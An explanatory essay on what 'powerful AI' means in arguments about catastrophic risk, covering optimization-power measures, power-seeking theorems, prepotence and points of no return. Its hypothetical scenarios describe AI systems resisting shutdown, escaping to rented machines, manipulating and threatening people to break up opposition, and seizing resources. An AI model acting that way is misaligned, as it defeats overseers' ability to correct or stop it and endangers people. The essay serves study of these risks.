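# What "powerful AI" means in arguments about catastrophic risk

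## Why do arguments about AI catastrophe need a definition of "powerful"?

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often use the phrase "powerful AI", but they mean different things by it. Some mean a machine that is smarter than any human expert. Others mean a machine that can do most paid work, or a technology that transforms the economy. Under a narrower definition, an AI system is powerful if it could steer the world in ways that people could not stop.

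Suppose a company sets an AI system to expand its computing capacity, and the system pursues that aim by every means it can find. Engineers notice and shut it down, but copies are already running on rented machines abroad. Banks freeze its accounts, and it pays people to open new ones. Governments take stronger measures, but the system finds a way around each one. It keeps diverting the land, water and electricity that people need to data centres, until a great many people die.

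Suppose someone asks an AI system for a lethal pathogen, and it prints out a workable design. The system has no aim of its own, sends no messages, and would stop running as soon as anyone unplugged it. The person takes the printout to a laboratory, and a great many people die.

Both disasters kill people, but only the AI in the first is powerful in the sense just given. The difference matters for prevention because the AI in the second disaster can be switched off, but doing so doesn't save anyone.

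Writers who define "powerful AI" in other ways still tend to agree that it needs defining. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that the best place to start a discussion of AI's risks is to be precise about the level of AI under discussion. He then repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from his earlier essay. His definition is based on how advanced the system is, so it describes a different idea under the same name, best called "Amodei's powerful AI".

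### The two clauses

The definition has two parts, and a thing can satisfy either one without the other.

The first part is steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome from many starting points and correcting course when something gets in the way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. Its position paper, *The Problem*, uses Stockfish, the leading chess program, as its example of goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does, and if a move spoils its plan, it finds another route to checkmate. But it can steer only by making chess moves, so anyone can stop it by closing the laptop.

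The second part is that people could not stop it. A volcanic eruption meets this condition, but it isn't directed at any outcome. If a ridge diverts the lava away from a village, the lava doesn't change course to reach it. The pathogen in the second disaster may well be like the volcano once it is spreading. The AI that designed the pathogen meets neither condition, because it has done nothing since the printout.

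The word "could" also matters, because the definition describes a capacity that a system may have and never use. Similarly, an owner may not be strong enough to hold back a very large dog, even if the dog always walks to heel.

### Some basic terms

A few words recur in these arguments, and people slide between them easily. A locksmith will do as an example for most of them.

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, regardless of what it is connected to or what its goals are. A locksmith who can open almost any lock still has that capability when asleep. *Affordances* are the means of acting that people have given a system, such as internet access, money, laboratory equipment and people who follow its advice. The locksmith's affordances are a set of picks, a van and an address.

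*Agency* is making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A locksmith who finds the front door bolted, remembers that houses of this type have a cellar hatch and goes round the back is exercising agency. A skeleton key has none, however many doors it opens. (Talk of a machine's "objectives" can suggest longings or moods. MIRI mean something thinner: a system is goal-oriented if it persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, with or without anything like human desire.)

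*Power* is the ability to get an outcome in the actual world, where some people push back. It depends on capability and affordances, and also on what everybody else can do. The same locksmith with the same picks has less power on a street where every house has a guard. So power depends on circumstances in a way that capability doesn't. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which breaks the argument for catastrophe into steps, links the two explicitly. It counts a system as having advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". Whether a skill grants power therefore depends partly on the world, and can change even if the skill doesn't.

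Two more terms describe how things go wrong. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. The first disaster above is a loss of control, and the second is misuse. A real case could be both, if someone set a system loose on purpose.

The last two terms describe sizes of disaster. A *global catastrophe* does severe harm across the world but leaves humanity able to recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918, for example, killed tens of millions of people, but their societies carried on. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. After such a loss, humanity would be like an adult under a guardianship that no court can lift, who may be healthy and well fed but will never again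 decide anything important. Carlsmith uses a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Some authors deliberately consider only extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020) give two reasons for doing so in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions that might lower the risk: extinction is relatively concrete, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Those are good reasons for a research agenda, but considering only extinction leaves out a world where people are comfortable but permanently powerless, which is one of the outcomes an unstoppable system might produce.

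### What a definition leaves open

Defining powerful AI is separate from predicting whether anyone will build it, but people often confuse the two. Grace and colleagues kept them separate in a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. As Critch and Krueger describe it, they first defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked when it would arrive. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, but respondents in Asia expected it in 30 years and those in North America in 74. They also asked how likely different long-run outcomes were. The median answers were 25% for a "good" outcome, 20% for an "extremely good" one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one such as human extinction.

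The forecasts themselves are a decade old and of little use now. But everyone who answered had the same definition in front of them, and it settled neither the date nor the outcome. (It is also a definition by task skill, with nothing in it about whether anyone could stop the machines.)

Whether any existing system meets a definition is a separate question, which has to be answered again for each generation of systems. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger judged that the systems of the day were too limited in capability and scope for their deployment to threaten humanity's existence. Their key term is "prepotence", which is closely related to powerful AI as defined here. They add that their scenarios describe what might happen and don't claim that it will.

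An AI can also be powerful under this definition without being hostile. In the podcast episode *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the host describes the hope of making a "corrigible" superintelligence, meaning one that can wield "a superhuman level of power over the world" and still obeys new instructions from humans. Perhaps nobody can build one, but the idea is coherent. Such a system would count as powerful because people could not stop it if it ever ceased to comply.

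A well-known argument holds that powerful systems will resist people even without ill will. According to MIRI, almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a capable goal-oriented system will treat a shutdown as an obstacle. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense that a wall is. This may be right, but it depends on premises that someone could consistently reject while accepting the definition, including that the system has persistent goals and that its developers failed to give it the goals they intended.

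Leaving such claims out of the definition also keeps them open to argument. *Keep The Future Human*, which argues against the present course of AI development, predicts that "we will lose control of" powerful AI. If "powerful" simply meant "out of control", this would be true by definition. Because it doesn't, the prediction could turn out false, and evidence can bear on it.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are also hard to compare without a definition. MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI above 90% if governments make no aggressive response in the near term. In a May 2022 update, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. Some of the gap surely reflects different levels of worry, but the estimates also have different conditions, and existential catastrophe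 includes more outcomes than extinction. We can't tell how much of the gap is disagreement unless we know which AI systems and which outcomes each estimate covers.

Intelligence is the most common stand-in for power in these arguments. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, that something "significantly smarter than humans" may start to reshape the environment towards its goals, and so could drive humans to extinction. Defining "powerful" by unstoppable steering covers only the reshaping, and leaves open how it relates to intelligence and to extinction. One reason to leave the link to intelligence open is Critch and Krueger's argument that AI could become a source of existential risk without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning.

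The second disaster shows a real drawback of the definition, which is that readers may take "not powerful" to mean "not dangerous". Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why thoughtful people disagree so strongly about the risk from artificial superintelligence, argues that the fundamental danger lies in the raw power such systems would confer and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He considers it secondary whether a "rogue" system gets out of control. He adds that many people find the rogue scenario implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk along with it. This is a fair warning about how the term can be misread, but it is less of an objection to having the term, since Nielsen's own point relies on telling the two kinds of danger apart.

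### Turing and Wiener

The idea that machines might take control is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872, and the first two mathematicians to discuss it in connection with computers both mention him.

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, questioned the common belief that you cannot make a machine think for you. Turing reasoned that thinking machines, if they came, would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described. In this argument, machines gain control by thinking better than people, but Turing does not explain what taking control would consist of or why people could not take it back.

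Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine no more intelligent than they are simply because it is fast, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall. He worried about a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts so fast and irrevocably that the information needed to intervene comes too late. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

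Wiener recognized that stopping something requires knowledge as well as the means to stop it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could stop production at any time, but may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have done so six months earlier. The factory fails both clauses of the definition of powerful AI, since it steers towards nothing beyond its own output and could be switched off.

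Another of Wiener's cases comes much closer. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed the country's survival. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers programs of his day could already beat the person who had programmed them.

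## What does it mean for a system to steer the world?

Wiener's war-game machine would do its damage by pursuing a score. A large asteroid could do much more damage by striking the Earth, but it would not be pursuing anything. It would just follow the path that gravity set. If astronomers gave it a small push years earlier, it would miss the Earth, and it would not correct its course.

Something's impact is how much it changes the world. How well it steers depends on whether those changes keep leading to the same outcome when circumstances vary. An asteroid can have a huge impact without steering at all, while the chess engine Stockfish steers extremely well but affects only a chessboard. Steering is harder to pin down than impact, and people who have tried to define it measure noticeably different things.

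### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts from the thought that if you know what a powerful agent prefers, you can predict that the world will end up somewhere high on its list, even if you can't tell how. To put a number on this, list all the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Then see which outcome actually came about, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. The resulting fraction is the chance that a blind draw would have done as well. The last step is to take a logarithm:

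optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

For example, a row of ten light switches has 1,024 possible arrangements. Suppose someone wants as many lights on as possible and gets all ten on. Only 1 arrangement in 1,024 is that good, so the result counts as 10 bits. With nine lights on, 11 arrangements are at least as good (all ten on, plus the ten ways of leaving one off), so the result counts as about 6.5 bits. Halving the number of arrangements that are at least as good adds one bit. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the fractions quickly become extremely small, as you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

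The number of bits depends on how the person ranks the arrangements. If they care only about the kitchen light, 512 arrangements are as good as having all ten lights on, so that result counts as 1 bit. If they want the house dark, it counts as 0 bits.

It also depends on what would have happened anyway. The calculation above treats every arrangement as equally likely. If each switch instead had a spring that left it on nine times out of ten, all ten lights would come on by themselves about 35% of the time, and getting them all on would count for only 1.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, makes this input explicit as a "default distribution", meaning what we expect to happen if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. We could find this out for light switches by watching them, but for an AI system acting in the world economy we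 would mostly be guessing. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to compare rougher methods against.

The choice of ranking causes more trouble, because anyone can invent one after the fact. On a ranking that puts "a crater exactly here" at the top, the asteroid scores an enormous number of bits. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that the existence of a mind with certain preferences is a hypothesis, and it has to improve our predictions by enough to justify the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, we can predict that without supposing that it wants to. Likewise, the laws of motion already predict the asteroid's path. Attributing goals to a system becomes useful when we can't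 predict its steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

Readers who commented on the essay found other gaps. One noticed that the measure doesn't count the time and other resources used to get the result. Someone who lights all ten bulbs with a master switch scores 10 bits, and so does someone who flips switches at random for a week until all ten are lit. The score also grows with the size of the problem, so wiring ten more bulbs to the same master switch would double it. Another reader asked how optimization power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. This mattered to Yudkowsky because he wanted an account of intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimization across many domains. It matters much less for a definition of powerful AI, because a system that achieves its goals through wealth still achieves them.

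### Prediction and steering

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, it will kill everybody. The book defines intelligence by the work it does, and divides that work into predicting the world and steering it. Its online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, the stock market and the chess program Stockfish both do some of the work of intelligence, since the market predicts short-term share prices and Stockfish steers chess games.

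They separate the two kinds of work because prediction has right answers. We can score a forecast against what happens, but some scoring rules reward overconfidence. Suppose the likelier of two outcomes happens 80% of the time, and a forecaster's reward is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Claiming to be certain of the likelier outcome earns 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% earns only 0.68. (The supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the times when the other outcome occurs.) Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive to exaggerate. Under a good rule, two forecasters with the same information will tend to agree as they improve, because there is only one world to predict.

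Skill at steering doesn't determine the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter and support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. As they use it, the theorem shows that anything pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had a set of probabilities and a "utility function" that weighs outcomes against each other. The theorem doesn't determine which outcomes the function favours. It strictly concerns choices between gambles whose odds are already known, so it gives better support to the claim that the destination is free than to the claim that an effective mind must have something like beliefs. More computing power may therefore correct an AI's prediction errors, but it won't give the AI a better destination.

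It can be easier to predict the result a strong player will achieve than the moves it will make to get there. The example in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) is again Stockfish, which we can be sure will beat any human even though we don't know which moves it will play. By contrast, we can predict where the asteroid will land only because we can predict its path.

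Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* that training can make a language model steer, in response to the objection that it only predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model according to how well it does at a task, and its outputs then have "a quality of steering". For example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word, but it will often steer the joke, in a very modest way, to a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could build an extremely good predictor that didn't steer, because good predictions take work. A physicist who wants to predict the result of an experiment may have to build the apparatus, find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan.

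A review in the magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses the book of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that builds its conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The criticism has some merit. If intelligence is skill at predicting and steering, then a superintelligence steers better than people by definition, and it's a short step to saying that it would win any conflict with them. But the definition doesn't settle whether a machine that outdoes people at mathematics or medicine is also better at steering governments and supply chains. That depends on the machine, though the everyday meaning of "intelligent" makes it easy to assume the answer is yes.

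### The perturbation test

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) does without one by looking at where a system tends to end up. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. We can test a system by starting it in many different states to see where it goes, then interfering partway to see whether it still gets there.

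His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0, works out which way to move the guess to bring its square closer to 2, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If you pause it and overwrite the guess with 1.7, the next step starts to correct the error, and the program eventually gives the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable while it was running. (Even here the basin has an edge. If you overwrite the guess with a negative number, the program heads for the negative root.)

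A team of builders passes the same test, because if you knock down a wall overnight, they rebuild it the next day. Billiard balls fail it, because moving one mid-game changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because a slight push puts it into a slightly different orbit, and it has no tendency to return to the old one. The asteroid fails for the same reason. A pathogen that reproduces and mutates is a harder case.

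The test also deals with Daniel Filan's awkward example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, a tiny part of all the places they might be, so a definition based on improbability may count it as an optimizer. Flint points out that the water starts inside the bottle and merely stays there; if you take a molecule out, it doesn't go back.

More surprisingly, a tree also passes Flint's test. If you move the soil, strip some leaves or even cut through the trunk, it will grow towards its full size again. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint therefore thinks we should ask about whole systems instead of looking for "the optimizer".

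This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to say that an *AI* is powerful. In the first disaster described earlier, an AI expanded its computing capacity with the help of rented machines and people it paid. On Flint's approach, the AI, the machines and the people together make up the system that steers. Showing that the expansion would stop without the AI isn't enough to single it out. In another example from Filan, a person without a working liver would stop making money, but nobody thinks the liver is an optimizer working towards wealth.

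Flint's idea of retargetability gives a better answer. A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can direct it towards a different target while it remains an optimizing system. His example is a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If you flip a sign in its code, it will move the ball to the highest point instead. Gravity also takes a ball to the bottom, but no tiny change to the valley will make the ball roll somewhere else. By this standard, the AI in the first disaster differs from the rented machines because changing its goal would redirect the whole operation, while changing the machines might stop the operation but wouldn't give it a new goal.

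The robot example also shows that a system can become sturdier and more fragile at once. If you build a barrier across the valley, gravity alone won't carry the ball past it, but a good robot can lift the ball over. The system with the robot can therefore recover from many more kinds of disturbance, but someone can now disable it by cutting one wire.

### Does a thermostat steer?

A thermostat also passes the perturbation test. If you open a window on a cold day, the temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the house warms up again. So if steering is half of what makes an AI system powerful, the definition can seem to include something harmless.

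The thermostat steers, but only a little. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, running from the ball in the valley to the ball with a robot. The more kinds of disturbance a system can cope with, the more it optimizes. A thermostat can handle a cold draught. But if you hold a candle under its sensor, the heating goes off and the house gets cold, and if the oil tank is empty, the thermostat just keeps the heating switched on. A caretaker told to keep the house at 20 degrees would move the candle and order more oil.

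The caretaker can also aim at more things. You can set a thermostat to 18 degrees or to 23, but you can't set it to repair the roof or get a refund from the oil company. A system can therefore be broad in two ways, in the obstacles it can overcome and in the targets it can reach, and it can have one kind of breadth without much of the other. A tree gets past many obstacles but has roughly one target. The reverse is true of a chatbot that will attempt any task but gives up at the first error message.

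Whether people could stop a system depends more on the range of obstacles it can get past than on the range of targets it can reach. The AI in the first disaster had only one aim, and that made it no easier to stop. But it's hard to see how a system could get past almost any obstacle without also being able to reach many different targets. To get round a frozen bank account, for example, it has to be able to earn money or persuade someone to open a new account, and each of those is itself a target. MIRI makes the related point that finishing a long task, when events keep disrupting plans, takes general skill at adapting to obstacles and a disposition to keep going.

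### Power as the ability to reach many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses breadth of targets as a formula. It follows a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with most goals, and physical restraint takes power away because it hinders most of them.

They work with a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states. It chooses an action, and its next state depends only on the current state and the action, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function R gives each state a number, and stands for a goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward two steps away counts for γ² of its value. For each reward function, let V(s) be the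 largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect starting from state s. The power of the state, which they write in capitals to mark the technical sense, is then:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward it gets for the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, since γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ ÷ (1 − γ).

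Suppose the agent stands in a room with three doors, each leading to a room that it can never leave. Each of those three rooms has a reward that is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent's best plan is always to choose the room with the highest reward and collect that reward forever. The total is that reward times γ ÷ (1 − γ), and the factor in front cancels this multiplier, leaving only the reward. So the POWER of the starting room is the average value of the largest of three random numbers. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the average of the largest is 1 minus the area under x³ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

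With one door, the agent has to take whatever reward is behind it, and the average reward is 1/2. With two doors the average is 2/3, and with n doors it is n ÷ (n + 1). Each extra door raises the average, but by less than the one before.

POWER describes a position, assuming perfect play by whoever occupies it. A beginner who takes over a grandmaster's winning chess position has as much POWER as the grandmaster had. In the terms used earlier, POWER is closer to a measure of affordances than of capability. A full account of steering needs capability too, since a system with many options may not know which one to choose.

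The figure also depends on which goals we average over. If we include only goals that reward a particular sealed room, that room has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose one path leads to a single sealed room and another to a hall with two. For any set of rewards that makes the single room the best, swapping its reward with that of a room off the hall makes the hall the better choice. If the three rewards are independent and uniform, as before, and the agent cares enough about the future, the hall is the better choice for two-thirds of goals.

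Once a system is switched off, it can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where shutdown works this way, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions, at least for an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run. In their Pac-Man example, staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open, so it is optimal for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's usual score. This is a mathematical version of MIRI's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay running.

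The proof assumes optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, but the systems people train are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore consider a wider range of ways to make decisions, including random ones, and replace the assumption of optimality with retargetability. A harder problem is that "most goals" means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards. Developers don't choose goals that way, and some goals are much more likely than others to end up in a real system. The theorem gives a reason to expect powerful systems to resist shutdown, but we can use POWER as a measure without accepting that prediction.

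### Opponents who respond

The POWER formula treats other people as part of the agent's environment. They may get in the agent's way, as the ghosts do in Pac-Man, but the model fixes in advance how they behave in each state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Adding a guard to the room with three doors shows what this leaves out. If the guard locks one door at random, the agent's average reward falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If the guard knows which room the agent wants most and locks that door, the agent has to settle for the second best of the three, which averages 1/2. Locking two doors at random would also reduce the average to 1/2, so knowing what the agent wants helps the guard as much as being able to lock a second door.

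Optimization power has a similar gap. If we only count outcomes, a checkmate is worth the same number of bits against a child as against the world champion. A default distribution that includes the opponent would distinguish the two, but only if we know beforehand how the opponent will play. Flint's disturbances are more like accidents. Somebody moves the ball or puts up a barrier, and the robot adjusts. A person who had watched the robot and wanted to stop it would disconnect its power cable instead.

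## When can people no longer stop an AI's effects?

People can stop a robot by disconnecting its power cable if it has only one cable and somebody can reach it. Effects that span the world are harder to stop. The phrase "people could not stop it" also doesn't specify which people would be trying, how well they would cooperate or how much they would be willing to lose. Critch and Krueger address much of this in their idea of prepotence by imagining that everyone is trying at once.

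### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions. The transformation has to be "at least as impactful as humanity", meaning at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It also has to be "unstoppable to humanity", meaning that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

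Changing how an AI transforms the world doesn't count as stopping the transformation. Suppose an AI system is covering the world's farmland with data centres, and people persuade it to build in the deserts first. They have gained something valuable, perhaps even their lives, but they haven't stopped the data centres from spreading.

Neither condition involves goals, so prepotence lacks the steering clause in the definition of powerful AI. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so the term covers both a single program and a whole industry of competing ones. Prepotence also depends on what would happen if a system were deployed, while powerful AI is defined by what a system could do. A corrigible superintelligence is therefore powerful but not prepotent, because people can stop its effects by asking it to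 stop.

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, because there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good as possible at controlling their surroundings. They describe three capabilities, any one of which might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

A system has *technological autonomy* if it can do new research better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. It might then build prepotent AI, or become prepotent itself by expanding its own work until people could no more resist it than other animals can resist human industry. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagines a small factory that can make more factories, do its own science and mine its own materials. If people tried to stop it, they might find that it already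 had nuclear weapons aimed at them.

*Replication speed* could be enough if a system copied itself and used up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus, which can kill a much larger and cleverer animal as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make copies. The virus only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. The comparison shows that a destroyer can be much less intelligent than its victim, but not that anyone could build a machine that copies itself so well. Critch finds this route less plausible than the self-sustaining factory.

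The third capability is *social acumen*, meaning enough skill at manipulation to get nations to hand over control of their resources. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to Hitler's influential use of language at a time of political unrest. This is good evidence that persuasion can help cause enormous harm, but weaker evidence that it can make anyone unstoppable, because Hitler also needed an army and a police force, and an alliance of other countries defeated him.

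### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger place prepotent AI in the middle of three nested categories. The widest is *transformative AI*, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for AI whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not anyone can stop them. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. The narrowest is *unsurvivable AI*, whose deployment would create conditions the human species couldn't survive. Unsurvivable AI must also be prepotent, because people who could reverse those conditions could survive them.

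Critch described to the Future of Life Institute an AI system that would be transformative but not prepotent. It sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that every roof soon has them. Fossil fuels become almost unnecessary, and countries depend on each other much less for energy. But the sales would stop if everybody agreed not to answer the door. A prepotent system could also be survivable, such as an unstoppable one that builds health and education infrastructure around the world. Critch considers this a dangerous goal, because people who aimed for it and missed could not correct the mistake.

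Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to be unsurvivable unless people work hard to make it survivable, and they call their reasoning the Human Fragility Argument. Machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars, but people need oxygen, water, complex food, and particular ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation. If an unstoppable system keeps changing the Earth without regard to human needs, it will probably eliminate one of these conditions eventually. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, where anyone who landed would almost certainly die.

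The comparison with a planet is less convincing than the rest of the argument, because developers wouldn't choose a system at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they don't try to estimate those odds. The argument is a good reason not to rely on luck, but we can't infer from it how likely a carefully designed system would be to kill everyone.

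Because the categories are nested, transformative AI would come into use first, then prepotent AI, then unsurvivable AI, though two or all three could come at once. Once transformative AI is in use, a huge change is coming, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. Once prepotent AI is in use, they can no longer do either, though they may be able to steer the change. Once unsurvivable AI is in use, they can no longer prevent human extinction.

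A system that was not prepotent when it was released can become so later. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group runs an AI system that manages the development of other AI, and the system is harmless only because it lacks one key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system learns about the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. A system may also become unstoppable without changing, if people fight a war among themselves and destroy the resources they would have needed to control it.

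### Could not stop, or would not?

The unanimity condition makes it hard for a technology to count as prepotent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch asks what would happen if all humans decided today never to use electricity again. He thinks they could probably manage it, though it would be very difficult. An AI technology that people depended on as much as electricity might therefore not be prepotent, even if they were very unlikely to agree to give it up.

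Real attempts to stop something seldom have everyone's support. One government might keep an AI system running because it brings in tax revenue, and another because its rival has one too. A system that people could stop but never do isn't prepotent, even if it eventually kills everyone.

Critch and Krueger recognise a similar possibility, which they call "extinctive" AI, where people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. They place this category between prepotent and unsurvivable AI, so it covers cases in which people can't stop the transformation but could still steer it into a form they would survive. Strictly by their definition, though, a system that people could stop altogether isn't prepotent, so people could also go extinct by failing to act against a system that falls outside the extinctive category.

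People may fail to stop an AI system because they can't or because they won't, and different things would help in each case. If they couldn't stop it once it was running, they would have to act before then. If they could stop it but were unwilling to, a treaty, an election or a frightening accident might still change their minds. That possibility won't reassure anyone who expects the treaty to fail, and a forecast of how many people will die has to include both cases.

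The line is harder to draw when the AI itself causes the disagreement. Critch imagines a system with such good social skills that it gets elected to office and brokers deals between nations. Whenever people start to organise against it, it talks to them privately, threatens them or makes them offers until they fall out. Everybody wants it to stop, but nobody can hold a coalition together long enough to stop it. Critch counts this system as prepotent.

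Whether Critch's example meets the definition depends on what unanimity includes. The system's only defence is breaking up people's plans, so they could stop it if everyone were certain to carry out a joint plan whatever it said to them. But Critch and Krueger's condition is that people are "suddenly in unanimous agreement that the transformation should be reversed or stopped". That means people agree on an aim, and the system could then start undermining their agreement. On this reading, Critch's example qualifies, but a system that survives only because of ordinary rivalries between governments doesn't.

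On his web page for Critch and Krueger's paper, Critch describes prepotent AI more loosely, as AI that is "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort. He calls this a rough statement and refers readers to the paper for a more precise one. The phrase "very difficult" could include an AI technology as hard to give up as electricity.

### World domination and the point of no return

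The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a related idea, *decisive strategic advantage*, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term defines it as a position of superiority that would let an agent achieve complete world domination. The entry adds that whether a technology gives an agent this advantage depends on the agent's situation, because a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

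An AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but so could a government using an AI system that always obeys it. Everyone else may then be helpless, but the AI isn't prepotent, because its operators could stop it. Machines that copied themselves until they covered the Earth could be prepotent even if they had no plan to dominate anyone. A decisive strategic advantage is closer to powerful AI, since both describe what an agent could do if it tried. But the definition of powerful AI doesn't require complete domination. An AI might take irreversible control of the world's energy supply without trying to control how people run their schools.

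People may also lose their chance to prevent a takeover long before it happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that anyone planning to reduce AI risk should think about the *point of no return*, the day when they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals. Other developers will soon release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
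- Weak, specialised AI systems spread through the economy and become more capable much faster than safety research advances. They make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

No AI controls the world yet in any of these cases. In the second and third, a united humanity could probably still stop the machines, but humanity isn't going to unite. The point of no return can therefore come before any system is prepotent, because it depends on what people would actually do. Kokotajlo later added a note to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* saying that he should have separated AI-induced points of no return from others, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could also end someone's ability to reduce AI risk.

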